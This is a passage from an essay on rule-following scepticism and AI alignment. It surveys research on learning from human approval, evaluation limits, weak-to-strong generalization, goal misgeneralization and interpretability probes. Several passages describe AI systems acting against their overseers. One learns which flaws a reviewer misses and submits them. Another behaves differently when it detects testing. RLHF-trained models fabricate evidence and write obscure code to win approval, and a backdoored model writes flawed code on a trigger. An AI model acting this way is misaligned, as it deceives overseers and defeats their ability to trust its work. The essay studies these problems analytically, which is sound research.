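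If verdicts are evidence, a developer can ask how strong each one is. Suppose that half of the long patches have a flaw, and that the reviewer notices a flaw in a long patch one time in ten and never complains about a sound one. When she approves a long patch, the probability that it is sound is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53

Her approval of the long patch has raised the probability that it has no flaws from 50 percent to 53 percent. On short patches, where she misses nothing, her approval would raise it to 100 percent. If an AI system learns which flaws she never notices and submits patches with only those flaws, the developer learns nothing from her approval of a long patch.

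On this version, approval no longer defines alignment. If an output's value is prior to its approval, a system could have a perfect record of approval and still produce bad outputs. One can restore the approval-based definition by appealing to what the evaluator would approve if she judged correctly, but the definition then depends entirely on what counts as judging correctly. Under certain conditions she may even approve exactly the good outputs, but she would approve them because they were good.

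The change also affects outputs that she can check. Suppose the company's program adds a hidden fee to customers' bills. The reviewer has approved hundreds of short patches to the program, all free of flaws. If hidden fees are wrong, she ought to have rejected the patches that introduced this one, so the rule she ought to follow conflicts with some of her past verdicts. The rival rules fit all of those verdicts, so this rule isn't one of them. Which rule her verdicts express is therefore a separate question from what the AI system ought to do.

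A defender of approval will find this alarming, because people can observe approval but not value directly. A system trained to pursue value whatever anyone thinks might override the reviewer because it has calculated that she is wrong, and that calculation might be mistaken. This is a serious objection to building such a system, but a weaker one to the claim about what makes outputs good. When a jury acquits a man, he goes free and everyone should respect that, but the verdict doesn't make him innocent. Likewise, the company can refuse to release anything without the reviewer's approval and still admit that her approval doesn't make a patch good.

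### Which standard, and what "good" means

The defender still has to say which standard the verdicts are evidence of. A patch can be good code, good for the company's profits and bad for its customers. In the case of the hidden fee, the reviewer's verdicts were excellent evidence about the code but no evidence about its effect on customers, whom she may not have thought about. Even if value is independent of her opinion, that doesn't settle which of these values she was judging.

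Her job description does settle, at least roughly, which standard applies, because the company asked her to look for flaws. But then the standard depends on a fact about her situation, and independent facts about code determine only what meets it. The merit rule has the same two parts, since it refers to the standard the evaluator cares about. If the defender keeps this reference to her, Kripke's sceptic can ask what makes one standard hers. If the defender removes it and says that the system should do whatever is best all things considered, the sceptic's question about her no longer matters. But the defender is then telling the company what it ought to want, and the company, which ordered a tool for fixing code, may reasonably ask who decided that.

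The sceptic can also raise this doubt about the word "good". Let a thing be "quood" if it is good and exists before 2050, or is bad and exists from 2050 on. Everything that anyone has called good so far has been quood as well. So perhaps the panel's members have always meant "quood" by "good", and should approve a plan that makes pensioners destitute in 2060.

The question of what the word means is the same as it was for "plus", and it needs the same sort of answer. But the defender has a reply that isn't available for arithmetic. Someone who means quus does nothing wrong, as long as she warns the people she is counting for. If the panel's members meant quood, they would still have a reason not to make pensioners destitute, because destitution in 2060 would be as bad for those who suffer it as destitution today. On this view, value gives people reasons to act whichever word they have for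 it, so the panel's past usage doesn't have to pick it out.

The sceptic could next challenge "ought" and "reason". The defender's own answer uses these words, so he can't meet the challenge by defining them. He will probably say, as Ginsborg does of "appropriate", that some normative concept has to be basic. That is a reasonable place to stop for anyone who already believes there are reasons of this kind, but it won't persuade someone who, like Mackie, finds them too strange to exist.

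For code, the defender hardly needs such reasons. Given that people want the program to run, the two lines are a reason to reject the patch, and even Mackie could agree. But the defender does need them for the pension plan, because he has to claim that there is a right weight for fairness to the young, or at least a range of weights that are not mistaken, even where informed and patient people disagree. Their disagreement doesn't refute him, since people have disagreed for centuries about questions that had an answer. But even if he is right, the panel cannot measure the weight and has to rely on its members' judgements about which arguments are good.

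### Corrections at every level

The AI researcher Abram Demski wants systems to learn from those judgements without treating any of them as final. In *Pointing at Normativity* (2020), he distinguishes two senses of human values. In the descriptive sense, a person's values are whatever is in her brain or her behaviour. In the normative sense, he writes, "there is no ground truth for human values", only a process of revising them, in which the standard for a legitimate revision can also be revised. He worries that many methods for learning values stop at a stand-in, such as what people say they want or what they choose, and treat it as the real thing.

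Demski reaches this view by asking what a person should do, which depends on the person's goals and beliefs. The person may be unsure of both, and also unsure how to turn uncertain goals and beliefs into a decision. People can reasonably doubt how to use any list of inputs we call complete, and this doubt adds another level. Demski proposes that a system should learn about all of these levels.

His later post *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* explains what this would require. The reviewer's work can illustrate it:

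- No feedback is absolute, so she should be able to say that she is only 60 percent sure of a verdict.
- The system can reinterpret old feedback. When the long patch crashes, it can go back over her other approvals of long patches and give them less weight.
- She can judge how the system reached an answer as well as the answer itself. She might accept a patch and still object that the system chose it by predicting what she would overlook.
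- Her objections apply to the whole process. If one part of the system judged the others and nobody could correct that part, a mistake in it would be permanent.
- What the system learns at one level carries over to the rest, because people can't give feedback at more than a few levels.

The third item would help most in choosing between the rival rules. The merit rule and the appearance rule give the same verdicts on short patches, but a system that looks for flaws reasons differently from one that models the reviewer. If the reviewer could see that reasoning, she could reject the kind that models her without checking any long patches. The post's author says in a reply to a comment that he is trying to design the system people would want if they had "magical transparency tools".

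Nobody had such a design when he wrote. In a reply to a different comment, he mentions that the system's endorsement of a hypothesis may be circular, depending on how much it endorses that same hypothesis. He found it quite unclear how such a system should revise its beliefs given new evidence. His first attempt, which merged the levels into one process, left no way to reinterpret old feedback.

The obvious objection is that an endless series of levels never settles anything. Demski compares two kinds of infinity. In the ordering of levels, the first infinite position, ω, is followed by ω + 1, so a system that merely sat above all the finite levels would still need a supervisor. But adding one to the size of a countably infinite collection leaves it unchanged (ℵ₀ + 1 = ℵ₀). Demski wants a system of this second kind, which already oversees itself, so another level would add nothing. The comparison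 clarifies his aim but doesn't show that such a system exists.

A commenter called Bunthut pointed out that the system can't be free to revise everything, because it needs some fixed assumptions to operate at all. Demski granted that something would stay fixed and compared it to computer hardware, which is rigid but allows almost any program. This is a sensible reply about engineering, but it doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, because hardware that allows almost any program doesn't determine which rule the system is following.

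Whether corrections settle the verdict depends on how they change from round to round. With the scores used earlier, the pension plan passes if the weight of benefit is above one third. Suppose the system starts at 0.2, and successive rounds of criticism change the weight by +0.3, −0.15, +0.075 and so on, halving each time. The weight goes from 0.2 to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.425, and approaches 0.4. The plan passes after the first correction and never fails again, although the corrections never end. If the corrections instead alternate between +0.3 and −0.3, the weight keeps moving between 0.2 and 0.5, and the plan alternates between failing and passing indefinitely.

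So an endless hierarchy can give a definite verdict, but only if people's criticisms shrink in this way, which the hierarchy doesn't guarantee. In practice people will also make only finitely many corrections, which Kripke's sceptic can continue in more than one way. Even if the weight did settle at 0.4, a believer in independent value would say that 0.4 might be wrong. Demski would presumably treat that doubt as one more criticism for the system to consider.

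He doesn't expect the process to define human values completely. Answering another comment, he says that people can stop teaching the system when its uncertainty is close enough to their own. This seems a good aim for the pension plan. A system as unsure as the panel about fairness to the young would not settle that question by accident, and it could show the panel that its verdict depended on the weight. People's uncertainty is the wrong target for the long patch, because the reviewer is confident and mistaken. It would be more useful for her to correct the system's reasoning, provided that someone can find out whether a trained system looks for flaws or predicts what she will see.

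## What experiments on trained models can and cannot settle

Suppose the company trains two AI systems on the reviewer's 1,000 verdicts, and they differ only in the random numbers they started from. They agree about every short patch, but one rejects the 50,000-line patch and the other approves it. A trained system returns a verdict on any input, so training always extends approval in some way. A learning system's inductive bias is whatever makes it settle on one of the many rules that fit its data, including its design, what it learned earlier and luck.

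An engineer can find out a good deal about which rule each system acquired, but the result does not decide which rule was correct. Suppose nearly every system trained on the reviewer's verdicts rejected the long patch. This would show that such systems learn the merit rule more easily, and a defender of naturalness might count it as weak evidence that the merit rule is the more natural one. But if next year's systems had a different design and mostly approved the patch, nobody would conclude that the reviewer's standard had changed. The dispositional answer was worth considering because her own reactions could plausibly settle what she meant, and that reason does not extend to the reactions of a machine that someone else designed.

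### Sums longer than any in training

Addition is the easiest task for seeing which rule a system acquired, because everyone agrees on the right answers. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher trained six language models to add numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

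| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |

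The first three models add accurately within their training length and hardly at all beyond it. The other three never learned to add short numbers reliably, so their collapse is weak evidence about how a learned rule extends. Occasional mistakes can't explain Lucie-7B's drop in accuracy. If it had kept making mistakes at the same rate as on shorter numbers, it would have got well over 95 percent of the slightly longer sums right.

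What the model did acquire is less clear. It may have learned some function that differs from addition above 30 digits, or it may have learned to add but lost track of the digits in longer numbers. Barman, Naim and Asher expect a system that has the rule to get worse gradually, so they take a sudden collapse as a sign that it lacks the rule. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display also fails suddenly, and people still say that it adds. The three authors acknowledge that longer numbers test both the ability to represent the number and the ability to apply the procedure, and that their experiments don't fully separate the two.

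They also trained Qwen3-0.6B with an extra signal that marks each digit's column but contains no instructions for carrying. Accuracy rose from 0 to about 73 percent on numbers one or two digits longer than the training length, and from 0 to 34 percent on numbers three or four digits longer. Both versions learned from the same kind of sums, so the difference came from the inductive bias the signal added.

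Right answers don't show that a model used the intended rule either. In one test, the researchers spelled out a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked the models to write down every step. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right. An evaluator who saw only the sums would have approved all 90, but the model carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of them.

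A further test used 214 pairs of word problems. In the first problem of one pair, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In the second, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 53 and 89, and sells the rest for $17 each. The same formula, (a − b − c) × d, solves both. Models had to write the formula for the first problem and use it on the second. Two models solved the second problem 91.6 and 90.2 percent of the time when they worked on it directly, but 86.9 and 72.0 percent of the time when they had to use their own formula. With much larger quantities, the scores with the formula fell to 43.5 and 30.4 percent.

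### What a finite test can identify

An engineer who tests a system for months still sees its behaviour in only finitely many situations. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that such tests can leave open which system the engineer has, on three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour in only finitely many situations.
- The possible systems include some whose behaviour depends on cues about whether someone is testing them.
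- At least two possible systems behave identically in every tested situation and differently in some others.

The proof is short, because two systems that behave identically in a test produce the same results. The test therefore doesn't show which of the systems that would pass is the one the engineer has. The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional, and says it holds where no inductive bias or other constraint fixes what the system does outside the tests. So the theorem gives a developer reason to worry only to the extent that he believes there are pairs of systems that behave the same in the tests but differently outside them. For the reviewer there clearly is such a pair, the merit rule and the appearance rule.

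Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation. It behaved differently on equivalent prompts without the signal. He built in this behaviour deliberately to show that such a system can exist, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce one.

He also derives a limit on how far a system's behaviour in use can differ from its behaviour under test. The probability of any kind of action can differ between the two by at most √(2I), where I is the information, in nats, that the system gets from its surroundings about whether it is being tested. If I is 0.005, the difference is at most ten percentage points. A developer can therefore gain some assurance by making tests look like ordinary work.

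This doesn't help much with outputs that people can't check. A developer can make a test look like a normal request, but can't make a 50,000-line patch look like a 300-line one. If the system can always tell a long patch from a short one, I reaches its maximum of about 0.69 and the formula gives a limit of about 1.18. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so this limit rules nothing out.

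Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, starts from the evaluator. He treats her feedback as a channel that can carry only so much information about what she wants. In the simplest case, with M equally likely possibilities and a capacity of C bits, a system that has to identify the right one fails with a probability of at least

1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

There are 1,024 ways to extend the reviewer's record to ten unjudged patches, so log₂ M is 10. If her feedback carries at most 4 bits about which extension she wants, the system picks a wrong one at least half the time. More labels don't lower this minimum error rate unless the capacity of the feedback increases. But Cao defines the target as "what humans truly want" and assumes there is one. If nothing makes one of the 1,024 extensions the one she wants, no choice is wrong in the sense his theorem requires.

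### Weak supervisors and easy problems

The theorems don't show which of the possible rules a system tends to acquire. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), working at OpenAI, designed an experiment on this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They put a small language model in the place of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Their measure is

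share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is that of the copy trained on correct answers. If the supervisor gets 60 percent right, the ceiling is 90 and the student gets 75, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied all of its supervisor's verdicts would score 0. It would be following an appearance rule, with the small model as the evaluator. A student that used everything it knew to find the right answer would score 1.

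On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two, so it had learned to do better than its supervisor. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward model, the task closest to the reviewer's, it usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap.

Burns and colleagues found signs of the appearance rule in the training itself. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to copy the supervisor's errors. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The change didn't help in every setting. A later theoretical study, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong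 Generalization* (2025), likewise traces the limits to the supervisor and the training objective, and advises against training the student for too long.

Larger student models agreed less with their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, which is encouraging. However, Burns and colleagues warn that copying those mistakes may be easier to avoid in their experiment than it will be with future systems. A large model is unlikely to have learned what errors a small model makes, but a very capable system will probably know very well what people believe.

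In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave models easy questions with correct answers, such as high-school science, and tested them on hard ones, such as college science. Across four sets of questions, training on easy questions usually produced 70 to 100 percent of the improvement that training on hard questions did. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge a model already has, whatever its level of difficulty. The effect may weaken when the gap in difficulty is large.

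Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, applied this to evaluators. They trained reward models on competition mathematics of levels 1 to 3, partly by marking individual steps, and used them to judge solutions to problems of levels 4 and 5. The reward models remained useful on the hard problems. With their help, a model with 34 billion adjustable numbers solved 52.5 percent of a 500-problem test covering all five levels. (Systems have become far better at mathematics since, but the experiment was about how judgement transfers.)

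These results suggest that the merit rule is easier to learn than a sceptic might expect. But the models had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, much of which contained correct answers to questions as hard as the test questions. Burns and colleagues list this as a weakness of their set-up. Training on the easy examples may have led the models to use skills they already had. For a proof or a program beyond anything people have written, the system would have to learn the skill from somewhere else, and nobody has tested whether training on easy verdicts would still lead the system to use it.

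### Coins, lines and gems

An agent can also learn a skill well and use it for the wrong purpose. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game that rewards it for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent acts competently but seems to pursue a different objective from the one its designers intended.

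Even then, its behaviour was consistent with two objectives, moving right and reaching the tall wall at the end. The researchers could build levels in which these objectives led to different behaviour, and the results favoured moving right. Long patches with hidden flaws would likewise distinguish between possible objectives for the reviewer's system.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. So the training examples didn't have to cover every position, as long as they separated the coin from the wall. This is hopeful for the reviewer, because a few patches whose flaws she first missed and then learned about might teach a system to look for flaws. But a system could also learn to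 imitate a slightly better reviewer, as Christiano and colleagues feared. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another approach, in which an agent kept learning in the new levels without reward information and, according to the paper, generalised to the right goal.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time (in 102 trials, not counting those where the red line was in its way). They say this was a mistake "if it is meant to collect lines". The training was consistent with pursuing either the colour or the shape, so the designers would have to say which they had in mind. If they had never thought about it, the agent didn't misunderstand them. Running more trials would make the 89 percent figure more exact, but it wouldn't show whether choosing the gem was a mistake.

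For this reason, the formal definition of goal misgeneralisation includes a low reward in the new environment. That reward has to be specified before anyone can call the agent's behaviour a failure. The designers had specified it for CoinRun but not for the gem, and it is also unspecified for the evaluator with the sixty-year pension plan. Benefit and fairness had always gone together in her small budgets, as yellowness and lines had in the gem's case.

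### When training for approval teaches a model to persuade

The reviewer's system is judged by a person, who can be fooled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when a model is trained for human approval. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and they earned more money for judging correctly.

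After the model was trained, evaluators' approval rate for its programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. Approval of its answers rose by 6.0 or 9.4 points, depending on the reward model, and their accuracy also hardly improved. More worryingly, evaluators accepted a larger share of the wrong outputs. In one version of the question-answering experiment, they accepted 41.0 percent of wrong answers before training and 65.1 percent afterwards. For wrong programs, the acceptance rate rose by 18.3 points.

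The trained models had become better at appearing correct. They invented or selected evidence, and they wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others. Nobody had instructed them to do this, and Wen and colleagues see it as a consequence of ordinary training practice.

The models were trained on a stand-in for the evaluators' verdicts. For the programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests in the set, which the researchers chose because people tend to check programs with a few simple tests. This stand-in agreed with human verdicts almost as well as two people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). The models were also small by current standards. So the experiment shows that training for approval can teach a model to produce what passes the appearance rule, but it doesn't show that this must happen or how often it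 happens in today's systems.

It does count against the hope that if evaluators mean to approve only correct answers, a system trained on their approval will learn that standard. These evaluators wanted correct answers and were paid to find them, but the trained models moved towards answers that would persuade them, whatever standard their verdicts expressed.

### Where the correct answers came from

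Wen and colleagues had to know which answers were wrong before they could report that 65.1 percent of them had fooled someone. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers to the reading questions, and a set of tests, about 34 on average, had determined whether a program was correct. In effect, the researchers compared a hurried evaluator with a real version of the idealised evaluator, who has more time and better tools.

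The other experiments depend on the same advantage. Burns and colleagues had correct labels that they withheld from the student, Sun and colleagues had the solutions to the hard problems, and anyone can check addition. Burns and colleagues note that they allowed themselves to use the labels for scientific purposes, but that nobody will have such labels for tasks that people can't evaluate.

Their results are therefore evidence about whether a system acquires a rule that is already fixed. Such evidence is valuable for the long patch, where engineers can plant flaws, hide them from the reviewer and count how many the system reports. If it reports nearly all of them, including kinds that nobody showed it in training, the company has good reason to think that the system acquired something close to the merit rule. The planted flaws count as flaws because they crash the program, and engineers can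 establish that without experimenting on the system.

One could try a similar experiment for the pension plan. The evaluator scores many small budgets in which benefit and fairness agree. A system trained on her scores predicts how she will score a new budget in which the two conflict, and then she scores it herself. If she would already have chosen fairness without hesitation, the experiment tests whether the system learned a standard she had. But suppose she had no view, thinks for a week and chooses benefit. A system that predicted fairness is then marked wrong, although it made its prediction before she had a view, and her answer created the label it is scored against. The experiment can't distinguish these two cases, because it scores predictions the same way in both.

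*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* argues that a high score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions on which developers compare models, shows only that a model agrees with a record of past judgements. That record stays fixed, whereas people correct one another's use of a word as new cases come up.

### Looking inside the model

Demski wanted people to be able to judge both a system's answers and how it reaches them. To judge the reviewer's system this way, engineers would have to read its internal calculations and tell whether it traces memory use or predicts her reaction.

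Present methods are a long way from this. A probe is a simple detector trained to read some property from a model's internal activity. Researchers had deliberately trained one model to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared. Given one flawed and one sound output, a probe ranked them correctly 99.3 percent of the time. When Wen and colleagues applied the same method to models that had learned to mislead through ordinary training, it did no better than chance. Perhaps the deliberately sabotaged model had a clear internal difference between its two ways of working, while the other models wrote what persuades people and had no internal sign that it was wrong.

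Finding the right information inside a model also doesn't show that the model uses it. Barman, Naim and Asher used a probe to look for the last digit of the sum in Llama-3.2-1B. After plain training, the probe recovered the digit 12.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. After extra training designed to make the model represent numbers better, that rose to 84.8 percent. The model still got only 0.1 percent of sums right when the numbers were three or four digits longer than those in training. Similarly, a system could represent a flaw in line 41,007 and base its verdict on something else.

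Engineers would have to find out which internal quantities the verdict depends on. They could change only the part that seems to represent "this patch has a flaw" and see whether the verdict changes, then do the same with the part that seems to represent "the reviewer will object". If only the first change affects the verdict, the system is probably not following the appearance rule. This would be much better evidence than another thousand verdicts on short patches.

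The engineers still have to work out what each part represents from patches they can check. A part that responds to every flaw in short patches may represent all flaws or only the kinds that people notice. Santos-Grueiro observes that it is an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to alignment and not to a superficial shortcut. The engineers are better placed than Kripke's speaker because they can examine how the part works. If it follows each piece of memory from release to use, and does not use the patch's length or any representation of the reviewer, then the length rule and the appearance rule describe it poorly.

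The mechanism may fail at very large sizes, as the adding models did. The engineers will call this an error, as the owner of a faulty calculator would, because they knew before inspecting the system's internals that they wanted it to find flaws.

A complete reading of the system would also show how it weighs benefit against fairness. Of two systems trained on the evaluator's small budgets, one might give benefit a weight of 0.2 and the other 0.9. Both weights fit everything she has approved, but with the scores used earlier, the first system would reject the pension plan and the second would approve it. The engineers could tell her exactly what each system would do and why, and she could then choose between them, but they couldn't tell her which weight was the correct interpretation of her approvals.
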